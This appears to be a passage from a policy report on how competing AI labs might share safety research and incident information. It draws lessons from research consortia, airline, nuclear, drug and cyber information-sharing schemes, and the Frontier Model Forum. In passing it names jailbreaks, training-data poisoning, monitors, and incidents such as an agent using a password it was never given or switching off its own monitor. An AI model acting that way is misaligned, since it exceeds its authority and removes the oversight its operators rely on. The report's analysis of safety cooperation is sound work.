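A single project such as SEMATECH can't show how consortia usually affect their members. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, studied a large sample of companies and found that those that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. SEMATECH is estimated to have reduced its members' research spending, but the findings are compatible because joint research can either replace a company's own work or make that work more worthwhile.

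Their later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002), examines which consortia did best. It uses a nearly complete list of the research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored from 1980 to 1992, about 145 of which had enough data. Officials at the Japanese patent office identified the kinds of patents that matched each project's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted how many such patents each participant took out before, during and after the project, and compared participants with similar companies that did not take part.

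Firms that joined consortia did better, but only by about 5% in the most careful comparison. The consortia's success depended more on how similar the members' technology was and how basic the research was than on the project's budget, though Branstetter and Sakakibara could measure spending only roughly.

To measure how close two companies were in technology, they listed the number of patents each held in every field and calculated

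*T* = Σ *aₖbₖ* / √(Σ *aₖ*² × Σ *bₖ*²),

where *aₖ* and *bₖ* are the two companies' patents in field *k*. Two companies with nothing in common score 0, and two with the same mix of patents score 1. If one has 30 patents in lasers and 40 in sensors, and the other has 40 in lasers and 30 in sensors, they score 0.96. Consortia whose members scored higher produced more patents, and this held up in every version of the analysis. Members with similar technology presumably found each other's results easier to use.

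To measure competition, Branstetter and Sakakibara counted how often consortium members competed in the same product markets, using 591 narrowly defined markets. Consortia of close competitors tended to do worse, but this result disappeared when they compared members within the same consortium, and the estimate changed sign in a smaller sample. The result is therefore weak evidence for the theory that rivals have less reason to help each other.

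The result for basic research was much stronger. Research managers rated projects on a five-point scale from highly applied to basic. When a project was one point more basic, the ratio of a participant's patents after it began to its patents before was 1.7 to 1.8 times as high. One point is a big difference, because most projects were within about half a point of the average. This is some of the best support for the idea of rivals working together on precompetitive research. Whether a project had a central laboratory or left the members to work separately made no clear difference.

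Even in these consortia, companies seem to have held some work back. Many had to assign any patents from the joint work to the consortium. In a less strict version of the analysis, participants' lead in patenting shrank towards the end of a typical project and grew sharply after it ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies waited to patent useful discoveries until they could keep the patents. Companies also told interviewers that when a joint project looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel one in-house. A lab in a safety consortium could do the same, sending researchers to the joint project while another team worked on a version to sell.

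### How competitors limit what they do together

The Japanese projects had government sponsors who encouraged members to share. In *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, Oxley and Sampson (2004) studied 208 research alliances that companies negotiated for themselves. The alliances began in 1996, and each involved at least one maker of electronics or telecommunications equipment. Oxley and Sampson classified 63% as narrow, meaning the partners only did research together, and the rest as broad, meaning the partners also manufactured or marketed the result.

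Narrow alliances usually take longer to get a product to market, because the people who design it work less closely with the people who will make and sell it. Oxley and Sampson argue that competitors accept this delay to reveal less to each other.

They counted partners as product competitors if their main businesses fell under the same detailed industry code, and as geographic competitors if their headquarters were in the same country. Partners from the same country were clearly less likely to form broad alliances. The overall result for partners in the same industry was weaker. However, none of the 37 alliances that combined research with marketing but not manufacturing had partners in the same industry, compared with 15% of the research-only alliances.

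Companies that were behind in technology were less cautious about the scope of their alliances. Among alliances that covered research, manufacturing and marketing, 81% had no partner on a magazine's list of the top 100 technology companies, compared with 53% of research-only alliances. Firms that are trying to catch up have less to protect, so the labs most willing to work closely together may not be the ones with the best safety methods.

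Joint AI safety research would count as narrow in this study, since nobody expects OpenAI and Anthropic to market a model together. That is encouraging in one way, because direct competitors do form narrow alliances. But Oxley and Sampson couldn't measure how much partners told each other within the research itself. Two companies that exchanged test results once a year and two that shared a laboratory would both count as narrow.

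### Ownership or a smaller project?

A company that fears its partner can also ask for a stronger structure, such as an equity joint venture, in which each partner loses money if the venture fails and can see more of what the other is doing. Lioukas and Reuer (2020), in *Choosing Between Safeguards*, note that research on alliances has emphasised this choice of structure, although firms can also reduce the risk by changing the project itself.

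Oxley and Sampson expected competitors to favour joint ventures for the protection these offer. In their main analysis, however, partners in the same industry were more likely than others to rely on a contract instead. Alliances with more than two partners were more likely to be joint ventures, but no more likely to be narrow. Broad alliances were also more likely to be joint ventures, which suggests that companies do want more protection when they have more to expose.

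The unexpected result for competitors may be partly due to small numbers. Only 28 of Oxley and Sampson's alliances had partners in the same industry, and only 28 had more than two partners. Judging by the correlation they report, about 11 alliances were in both groups, which makes it hard to separate the effect of competition from the effect of the number of partners. An industry code is also a crude measure of competition, since two companies can share one but rarely sell to the same customers.

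Competitors may also have limited their research in ways that Oxley and Sampson's measure missed, for instance by splitting it into parts that each company could do on its own. They would then have had little need for a joint venture. It seems safer to expect that rival AI labs will want some protection than to predict which kind.

In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski examined the contracts of 142 American ventures between larger groups of companies, all registered under the 1984 law protecting joint research. Of the 128 ventures in the main analysis, 56 (44%) paid someone else to do most of the research. Only 19 let scientists or engineers move between member companies.

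Rivals were especially likely to hire an outsider to do the research. A typical increase in how closely members competed raised the chance of this from 47% to nearly 72%. Rivals were also less likely to exchange staff. Nearly all the ventures that hired an outsider split the cost equally, so members avoided paying for the same work twice. But Majewski points out that they gave up the chance to combine what they knew, which was much of the reason for encouraging joint research.

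AI labs could easily organise some safety work this way. They could pay an independent group to build a test for dangerous behaviour and all use the result. This arrangement would help less with the puzzling cases in the monitoring study, because both labs would have to tell the independent group most of what they didn't want to tell each other.

For *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*, Dyer and Powell interviewed participants in 18 government-funded research ventures with possible uses in the car industry, each with between 2 and 21 members. Participants described ventures with more than about eight members as less successful, because trust was harder to build and coordination costs were higher. They also described ventures between direct competitors as less successful. Ventures did better when the members had worked together before and when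 the same people stayed on the project.

Dyer and Powell drew these conclusions from interviews and didn't test them on other ventures. 12 of the 18 ventures they studied were still under way. They also suspect that joint work between competitors may turn out either very well or very badly, which an average would hide.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

| Case | Distance from the product | Pace | Public money | Number of firms |
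|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Manufacturing methods, then suppliers' equipment | A new generation of chips every few years | About half the budget until 1996 | 14 at first |
| VLSI project | Shared manufacturing problems in the common laboratory | A four-year project | About two fifths | 5 |
| Consortia studied by Branstetter and Sakakibara | From basic to highly applied | Half ended four to eight years after they began | Usually some | Varied |
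| Alliances studied by Oxley and Sampson | Mostly improvements to existing technology | Fast | Not recorded | Usually 2 |
| Joint AI safety research | From theories of training to monitors for current products | New models every few months | Little | A handful |

The number of firms is the easiest part of the comparison. There are no more of the most important frontier labs than there were firms in the VLSI project, and far fewer than the number at which Dyer and Powell's participants ran into trouble.

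How close research is to a product varies more within AI safety than between AI and chips. A mathematical theory of how training changes a model resembles the basic research that did well in Japan. Training a model not to delete its user's files is more like a chipmaker's manufacturing process, because the company that does it best can win customers. Test software may be more like the equipment SEMATECH worked on, since every lab needs it and few expect to make money selling it. Labs will probably find such work easier to share, even when it is practical.

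Frontier labs are probably more alike than the members of most Japanese consortia, in their technology and what they sell. Consortium members averaged 0.47 for technological similarity and 0.17 for shared markets, and no consortium scored above 0.77 for shared markets. Similar technology should help the labs use each other's results, and the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that competition hurts. But few of the consortia are likely to have had members that competed as closely as the labs do, so applying these findings to the labs is a guess that goes beyond the data.

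Speed is a much bigger difference. A four-year project that labs had started when ChatGPT came out would be ending in late 2026, and most of the models it was meant to study would have been out of use for a long time. If a safety consortium gave its members a head start of six to nine months, as SEMATECH did with equipment, labs outside it might release several models before they got the results. One advantage of fast progress is that secrets go out of date. A lab might be willing to share a year-old training method that it would have guarded closely when it was new.

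The large AI labs don't need $100 million a year from a government as much as chipmakers did in 1987, but public money might still help them stick with a project. Dyer and Powell's participants said that a government grant made senior managers more committed to a project and stopped them from constantly reconsidering it, though it also made the plan harder to change. An AI lab that moves its safety researchers every time a new model is due might benefit from some of that stability, as long as it could still change the plan when the models changed.

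The studies measured patents, spending or participants' satisfaction, which give some indication of how useful the research was to the companies that did it, but none measured safety. A consortium that prevented an accident at a competitor might produce no patents and look like a failure by these measures.

### The consortia that never formed

All this evidence comes from projects that got started. Oxley and Sampson used a database of announced alliances, which is far from complete. Majewski could read only the contracts that companies had chosen to file, which covered about 15% of the registered ventures. Branstetter and Sakakibara had the best list, but it doesn't include projects that companies discussed and dropped.

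Some attempts to form consortia failed publicly. In 1989 seven American companies, several of them SEMATECH members, announced U.S. Memories, a joint venture to make memory chips. They gave up in January 1990, after too few computer makers agreed to invest. The venture needed far more money than a research consortium because it was meant for production. Still, a study of how consortia perform would leave it out, because it never began operating.

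Sakakibara (2002), in *Formation of R&D consortia*, followed 312 Japanese companies in 74 industries from 1969 to 1992. Companies joined consortia more often when competition in their industry was weak and when they had trouble keeping the benefits of their research to themselves. The rivals that appear in data on consortia may therefore compete less intensely than most, or have fewer secrets to protect from each other.

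Studying only the projects that form can make competition look harmless. Suppose 50 pairs of rivals and 50 pairs of companies that don't compete all want to do research together. Forty of the non-competing pairs go ahead, and 20 succeed. Only ten pairs of rivals go ahead, and five succeed. The success rate among the projects that formed is 50% in both groups, even though competition prevented 15 of the 20 successes the rivals might have had.

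## How rivals in other industries share safety information

Companies that would never plan research together may still tell each other about accidents and near misses. They can do this without agreeing on a research programme, and they usually reveal less than they would in a consortium. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug companies have shared safety information for years, while makers of self-driving cars mostly have not. Since 2015, US law has given companies legal protection when they share warnings about cyberattacks, but their use of the government's sharing system has been erratic.

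We can compare the five cases by what companies share, who holds the information, what protects a company that shares it, what the company gains by sharing or loses by refusing, and what resulted from the sharing.

### Self-driving cars

Of these companies, self-driving car makers are the most like AI labs. They train models on huge amounts of data and compete to have the most reliable one. They could help each other a good deal by sharing data, because a model may fail to recognise a danger that was rare in its training data, such as a person lying in the road.

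US rules require autonomous driving companies to report crashes, mostly on written forms that leave out much of what an engineer would want to know, and the companies rarely share more. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half came from the traditional car industry and half from organisations that specialise in autonomous driving, and three had academic affiliations.

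All twelve recognised the benefits of sharing. One complained that cars from many companies record the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. But none reported using outside data on crashes or near-crashes to design their own cars.

Earlier research had blamed privacy law and the difficulty of moving so much data. The interviewees thought companies could deal with both, since most already blur faces and can reduce the amount of data. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse. Antitrust law might be a similar excuse for AI labs.

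The interviewees worried more about what the data would reveal. A rival could learn what a company considers dangerous from the scenes it chose to save. The format and labels give clues to how the company trains its models, and a recording may come from an unreleased sensor. The failures show where the company's cars are weak, and the footage may raise questions about who was legally at fault.

Choosing and labelling the scenes is also expensive. An infrastructure manager said there was no easy way to find the twenty situations in which a vehicle struggles most. Another interviewee's company had stopped outsourcing its labelling and built a US team of 600 to 700 people to do it. Many interviewees said identifying a safety problem could take longer than solving it. If so, a company that shares a well-labelled set of near-crashes gives its rivals much of the work needed to solve those problems.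 Lab A's catalogue of its models' misbehaviour is valuable for the same reason.

The interviewees accepted that road safety is a public good, but saw knowledge of how to achieve it as their company's private advantage. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to find a solution is the first to sell it. Another said that "everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage".

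If each company believes its data is better than its rivals', some must be wrong, and that overconfidence alone could prevent a good trade. Suppose two companies' data would each be worth $10 million to the other, and sharing costs the owner half the value of its data in lost advantage. Both would gain $5 million from a swap. But if each values its own data at $14 million and its rival's at $6 million, each expects to lose $1 million and refuses.

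Twelve interviews are enough to discover reasons but not to measure how common they are. If one in five people in the industry held some view, a random sample of twelve would miss it only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). But Sandhaus and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, not at random, so the interviewees may have been more willing than most to discuss company practices. They all gave a Western point of view, and nobody observed them at work to check their accounts.

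The interviewees also worked with the data rather than deciding whether to release it, and a company lawyer might have taken privacy more seriously. And 2023 was a bad year for the industry, with layoffs at Waymo and reports on the closure of Argo AI, which may have made people unusually protective of their advantages.

Several interviewees said they would be more open to sharing with universities, which would improve their company's reputation without exposing it so directly to competitors. OpenAI made a similar choice when it worked on its unreleased checkpoints with Apollo Research instead of a rival lab.

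### Airlines

US airlines share safety information through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which began in 2007 and gets its funding from the Federal Aviation Administration. The airlines contribute flight recorder data and safety reports from crews and maintenance staff. According to ASIAS, the programme combines these with other information, such as public weather and air traffic data, to look for dangerous trends.

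MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, holds this information without the details that would show where it came from, and the airlines don't send it to each other. Agreements with the participants govern its use. NBAA, the business aviation trade association, calls confidentiality and non-punitive reporting foundational values of the programme. Under its own rules, the FAA also won't use flight data from approved programmes to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Without some protection like this, a pilot who had made an honest mistake would have a good reason not to report it.

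One early project examined the alarms that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. That work led a joint group of government and industry experts to adopt three safety measures in 2009, according to an ASIAS timeline. The next year, airlines began to receive benchmarks that let them compare themselves with the other participating airlines. An airline that gets twelve ground-proximity warnings in 10,000 flights can't tell from its own records whether that is a lot.

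AI labs would find it harder to hide in an average, because there are so few of them. If *n* companies see their average failure rate *m*, a company whose own rate is *x* can work out that the others average

(*nm* − *x*) / (*n* − 1).

Suppose Lab A has 2 failures per million conversations and learns that the average across participants is 5. If Lab B is the only other participant, Lab A knows that Lab B has 8. With five labs, Lab A learns only that the other four average 5.75. With 47 airlines, a participant learns almost nothing about any particular competitor. Removing names from AI transcripts may also do little to hide which lab they came from, since people who work with models every day can often recognise one by its style.

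ASIAS had 45 airlines and 15 business aircraft operators in August 2015. By April 2019 it had 47 airlines, 88 business operators, five manufacturers and several other organisations, according to NBAA (2019). The Flight Safety Foundation says the business operators joined at minimal cost and under tight security. It says they were willing to join because of routine work on pooling flight data that began about 15 years earlier.

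Growing membership suggests that participants find ASIAS useful, but it is hard to say how many accidents the programme has prevented. MITRE (2021) reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but most of that fall came before ASIAS existed. MITRE attributes the fall to new technology, regulation and an older joint safety programme. It also quotes Michael Huerta, a former head of the FAA, who said ASIAS had "directly contributed" to the country's safety record. The FAA pays for the programme, so the three safety measures of 2009 are better evidence than Huerta's statement.

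### Nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that meeting the government's minimum requirements was not enough, and recommended that the industry set and enforce higher standards for itself. Nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives the best description of how INPO dealt with plants and the regulator in its first decade. INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards higher than the law required. It also studied problems at individual plants and warned the others about those that might happen elsewhere. It could not fine or shut down a plant, and relied on pressure from the other companies.

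INPO kept its reports from the public, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could see them. The NRC required its inspectors at the plants to read INPO's evaluations, but did not let them keep copies or use the evaluations as a basis for regulatory action. The inspectors also had to check that the plant's owner had told the NRC about any significant safety issue INPO had found. A company could therefore be frank with INPO without giving the regulator a new reason to punish it, but could not use INPO's confidentiality to hide a serious problem.

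INPO's confidential warnings to the nuclear industry sometimes took the place of public ones. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year about possible safety problems. About twelve times in two years, its staff decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. In one case, they dropped a notice they had been preparing about a type of relief valve that had caused problems at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices anyway. A confidential channel between AI labs could have the same side effect if regulators came to think that warning the labs made a public warning unnecessary.

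The plants' owners had strong financial reasons to take part. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of the other large reactors have to contribute, up to a limit. With 100 reactors and $10 billion of damage beyond that insurance, the owners would owe $100 million per reactor. This shared liability raises *G* in the earlier inequality, which is what a company gains when its peers become safer. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If that is right, plants have little choice but to join, although membership is technically voluntary.

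Sharing safety information also posed little commercial risk, because most American electricity companies had regional monopolies in 1979. An operator in Pennsylvania could explain how it trained its staff without losing customers to one in California.

INPO has lasted for more than four decades, but its effect on accidents is hard to separate from that of tougher regulation. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in March 2009 that radiation from American commercial plants had injured no member of the public in over 50 years. That period includes the Three Mile Island accident and two decades before INPO existed. The witness also said that the industry and the government had greatly raised their standards since the accident.

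After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such organisation would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### Old drug tests

Drug companies compete much more directly than nuclear plants did, but they still shared a large amount of data. They test new drugs on animals before giving them to people, and *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases et al., 2012) estimates that about 35% of drug projects fail because these tests show the drug to be toxic. Companies seldom publish the results, so their archives, often on paper, held a lot of information about which kinds of chemicals harm which organs, and companies might repeat their rivals' failures.

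From 2010 to 2016, thirteen companies, including Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer and GlaxoSmithKline, pooled some of these reports in a European project called eTOX. They worked with universities and small firms, and the project had €18.7 million in total funding. Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit with experience of confidential data, held the database as the trusted intermediary, or "honest broker".

*The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes how each company sorted its data into four classes. Anyone could request public data. All the project's members could see non-confidential data, including the drug's chemical structure. For confidential data, members could see the toxicity results, but only the owner and Lhasa Limited held the structure and the pharmacological details. Researchers building models to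 predict toxicity could see both if they signed a secrecy agreement. Private data stayed with the owner, which could use it to check the project's models.

The partners also promised not to try to work out the hidden structures. Classes like these let a company's lawyers approve a partial but useful contribution when the company couldn't reveal everything.

Legal review still took a long time. Most companies needed permission from research directors and patent or licensing staff for each chemical structure, each report, or both. The companies also disagreed about what was sensitive, with some worrying most about drugs already on the market and others about drugs in development. By the end of 2012 the thirteen companies had cleared 2,904 reports, which is about a thousand a year, or roughly six a month for each company.

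Coordination costs also delayed the project, and would have done so even if every lawyer had given clearance immediately. By early 2012, two years into the project, the companies had identified 2,091 reports for sharing and sent 1,648 of them to contractors who would copy out the data. The contractors had finished 106, and only 15 were in the database. The companies had also described the same findings in so many ways that specialists eventually had to match 105,000 expressions to 7,300 standard terms.

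The eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) says that letting each company decide what was confidential kept the people building the models from using the data sooner. It advises future projects to set a target at the start for how much data companies will share openly.

Katharine Briggs, a research leader at Lhasa Limited, explains in *Big data for understanding small molecules; a case study* that companies often leave the decision to share data to legal and patent departments, which see the risks but not the benefits and so "say no by default". It is also hard to show that data will be useful before anyone has donated it. A safety team at an AI lab would have the same trouble explaining to its lawyers what a rival might find in 1,800 transcripts.

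The companies eventually shared a great deal. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* that by the end of 2016 the database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, with the chemical structure disclosed for 75% of them. They credit contracts, secure software, the honest broker, growing trust, political pressure and a snowball effect for the sharing. Companies could also run the project's software behind their own firewalls, so they didn't have to reveal which new drugs they were checking.

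Partners used the database to compare new drug candidates with similar chemicals, and built nearly 200 models to predict toxicity and related properties. In some cases they could compare a drug with a competitor's without further animal tests. This account comes from people who ran the project, and it doesn't measure whether fewer drugs failed or fewer patients were harmed.

The companies continued in a successor project, eTRANSAFE, and the clearance process improved. A survey of its members by Lhasa Limited (2022) found that they largely agreed on what to ask before releasing data: whether it is already public, whether it still matters strategically, and whether there is a patent or legal conflict. A company could also reclassify data later. Some members turned these questions into a standard procedure and could then respond more effectively to requests.

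AI labs could adopt such a procedure quickly, but they could not wait three years for it to work. Their old data should be easier to clear for sharing, though, because few labs will want to revive a language model from 2023, whereas a drug company may revive a failed chemical many years later for another disease.

### Cyberattack warnings

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage companies to share warnings by removing the legal risks. The act covers technical signs of an attack, called indicators, such as the internet address an attacker uses or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A company that follows the act's rules can't be sued for sharing indicators. It also doesn't break antitrust law by exchanging them with a competitor, or lose trade-secret protection by giving them to the government. Sharing is voluntary, but a company must first remove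 any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that let computers at companies and government agencies exchange cyber threat indicators within minutes. The service hides the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to reveal it. In theory this was close to ideal, because companies had legal protection and anonymity and didn't have to negotiate with each other.

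In the early years, many organisations received indicators but very few private ones sent any. A 2024 audit by the department's inspector general found that participation had dropped to its lowest level since 2017 and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The volume rose again by 2024, but a later audit found that a small number of participants supplied most of it.

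Congress has also made the protection less dependable. It let the Act expire at the end of September 2025, revived it in November, and early in 2026 extended it only until the end of September 2026. A company planning a sharing system around the law could not count on several years of protection.

This uncertainty can't explain the collapse in sharing between 2020 and 2022, because the Act was in force throughout. Sharing fell even though companies' immunity hadn't changed, so immunity alone doesn't guarantee much sharing.

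Immunity may still be useful. The auditors traced much of the decline to one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns, so the decline is weak evidence of whether private companies feared lawsuits. Companies can also share indicators through industry groups or commercial services, and the Act protects much of that activity too. They may have shared more there while using the government's service less.

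A simpler explanation for the lack of private contributions is that companies got little in return. Anyone who joined could receive the indicators without sending any, and an internet address isn't much help without an explanation of what the attacker did there. In terms of the inequality, immunity reduced the cost of sharing, but *R*, the value of what a company received, was low and didn't depend on what it contributed.

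The exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed for AI companies wouldn't give a lab a reason to send the first warning either.

### What the lasting arrangements have in common

| Case | What companies share | Who holds it | What protects the sharer | What compels or rewards sharing | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Little beyond required crash reports | Each company | Nothing beyond secrecy | Reporting rules | Companies duplicate each other's data |
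| Airlines (ASIAS) | Flight data and staff reports | MITRE | De-identification, limits on punishment | FAA funding, benchmarks | Specific safety measures, growing membership |
| Nuclear plants (INPO) | Evaluations and lessons from incidents | INPO | Confidential reports that the regulator can read but not act on | Peer pressure, shared liability, insurance | Lasted since 1979; effect on accidents hard to isolate |
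| Drug companies (eTOX) | Old animal tests | Lhasa Limited | Four classes of data, secrecy agreements | Project funding, access to others' data | 8,196 studies, regular use by companies |
| Cyberattack warnings | Technical indicators | US government | Immunity and anonymity | A free service, no duty to share | Large swings, few main contributors |

Airlines, nuclear plants and drug companies all gave their information to an organisation that didn't compete with them. AI labs could do this fairly easily because they already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and outside evaluators with the right skills. But a neutral organisation isn't enough by itself, since the government's cyber service fell short even though it wasn't a competitor either.

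Airlines and drug companies could also remove the most commercially sensitive part and still share something useful. A near-miss report is valuable without the airline's name, and a liver finding is still useful, though less so, without the drug's chemical structure. Makers of self-driving cars had a harder problem because their choice of scenes was the secret. AI labs have both kinds of information. They can easily remove sensitive details from a warning about a new way around safeguards, but it is harder to do this with Lab A's monitor.

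In the arrangements that lasted, members also received something they couldn't produce alone, such as an industry benchmark or twelve other companies' archives. AI labs would probably benefit in the same way if several contributed, since each has seen failures that the others haven't. But the first few are hard to recruit because there is still little for them to receive. Drug companies started with public backing and a common project, and nuclear plants had just had a serious scare.

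A regulator or funder was involved in all three successful cases. The FAA paid for ASIAS, the NRC inspected the plants that INPO evaluated, and eTOX was part of a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. AI labs face less outside pressure, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. No common insurance scheme makes one lab pay for another's accident, and although the labs share a reputation, damage to it has no fixed monetary cost.

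The biggest difference between AI labs and the successful cases is how much labs compete over the information they would share. Passengers choose flights mostly by price and schedule, and the nuclear plants barely competed. Drug companies did compete, but they mainly shared results from old projects. AI labs would often have to share methods that are winning them customers now.

We can't tell from these cases which conditions were essential, because the three successes have several things in common and the two disappointing cases differ from them in more than one way. But the cases fit the earlier conclusion that labs should find warnings easier to share than remedies, and they suggest that old results are also easier to share, especially through an outsider.

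### Are AI failures too hard to count?

A sceptic could object that aviation and nuclear power are misleading examples, because everyone can see when a plane crashes or a reactor shuts down. The law also requires plant owners to report certain events to the NRC, and terrain alarms go off on many airlines' planes for much the same reasons. But an AI model can give a thousand people bad medical advice without anyone noticing, or leave a flaw in a program that nobody finds for a year. Two labs may also disagree about whether an answer was a failure, as OpenAI discovered when its grader marked lawful advice to a landlord as unsafe.

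Uneven detection is a serious problem for any scheme that compares labs by the failures they report. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have 100 serious failures in a year. Lab A has good monitors and finds 80, while Lab B has poor ones and finds 20. If both report honestly, Lab B looks four times as safe. A lab could improve its apparent record by looking less carefully, which an airline can't do when the flight recorder logs every alarm.

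Makers of self-driving cars keep their crash data to themselves even though the crashes happen on public streets. Sandhaus and colleagues point out that these companies have no standard definition of safety, and that each company's own definition is part of what it wants to protect. If AI labs come to treat their definitions of failure the same way, commercial as well as technical reasons will make it hard to agree on common standards.

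The successful industries also had to work to develop standards. The drug companies began with 105,000 descriptions of what they had found in animals, and airlines had been collecting flight data for years before ASIAS. Labs could start with a few events that are easy to recognise, such as an agent using a password it was never given or switching off its own monitor. This approach would miss subtler failures, but two labs could at least count the same kinds of events.

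One advantage AI labs have over airlines is that they can test each other's reported failures directly. An airline that hears about a near miss can recreate it only roughly, in a simulator. If Lab A shares a prompt that made its model misbehave, Lab B can try the same prompt on its own model a thousand times that afternoon, without knowing how often Lab A's model failed or how Lab A fixed it.

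## Arrangements that lower the cost or the exposure

Lab B can try Lab A's prompt that afternoon only if Lab A's lawyers have already agreed to release it. If the lawyers need six weeks, criminals may discover the same prompt before Lab B can test it. Labs can avoid this delay by deciding in advance what they may share and on what terms.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share and how to protect it legally, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

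The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison its training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and members may share what they know about who is responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Sharing is voluntary, and only members can take part.

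A standing agreement mainly lowers coordination costs, because members settle confidentiality and competition law once instead of for every warning. If a separate approval takes six weeks, a year of preparation pays for itself after nine exchanges. (This flatters the agreement a little, since several companies' lawyers worked on it and somebody still has to check that each item fits a category.)

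The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared information of all three kinds, and it mentions collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". In a modest piece of joint research, the Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, meaning requests about biology or cybersecurity that could have a harmless or dangerous purpose. The exchange about Chinese distillation that Bloomberg Law reported in April 2026 also went through the Forum and would fit the category of threats.

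The three categories leave out most of what this kind of research produces. They don't obviously include a monitor, a training method or an explanation of why a model deceives people, although the "safety protocols" suggest that members sometimes share remedies too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, which lists news up to May 2026, still gives the same three categories.

Neither the text of the agreement nor the amount of information that members share is public. Sceptics have asked how many staff the Forum employs, whom they answer to, what its budget is and how many people at the labs do Forum work as part of their jobs. They point out that some industry bodies are powerful and others are an easy way to get good publicity. One reply is that labs could still use a private channel to share research they would never publish, because lawyers and press officers worry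 less about a confidential exchange.

That reply explains why the Forum could be useful but doesn't show that it is. The February update doesn't show this either, because it doesn't give the number of jailbreaks members shared. The Forum could publish the number of items in each category without revealing anything sensitive. Outsiders know about the sharp drop in the US government's cyberattack warnings only because somebody counted them.

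### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want common rules for testing models and reporting incidents, which they plan to set through the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the proposed body modelled on FINRA. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

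The fullest public account of the authority's tasks is 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some tests, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

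Common formats would save labs some translation work. If five labs record incidents in five different formats and each wants to read the other four's reports, they need 20 converters, but with a common format they need only five, one per lab. AI agents can write converters easily, though, so labs would save more work by agreeing on what counts as an incident. The drug companies in eTOX hadn't agreed on their terms in advance, so they had to reconcile them afterwards.

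Common tests could save more work. If a standards body checked an automatic grader once on every lab's models, each pair of labs would not have to repeat the manual checking OpenAI did when its grader misjudged Claude. Labs would still need their own tests so that they don't all miss the same flaws. Standards also do little about trade secrets, because a lab can meet a standard for reporting incidents without explaining how it fixed the problem.

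Membership is disputed. According to 李, the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but the authority could include them later if their models passed a capability threshold that it would set itself. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

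Gomez's concern is reasonable, because three companies that decide which models need an expensive audit could set the threshold where it hurts smaller rivals most. Leaving smaller developers out of the first round reduces that danger, but then the authority learns nothing about those developers' failures.

The Information reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch, and the authority's enforcement powers were still unclear. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

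### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can act as a trusted intermediary, receiving confidential information from rivals and passing on only what they have agreed to share. Lhasa Limited did this for the drug companies, and MITRE does it for airlines. The best example in AI is the non-profit METR.

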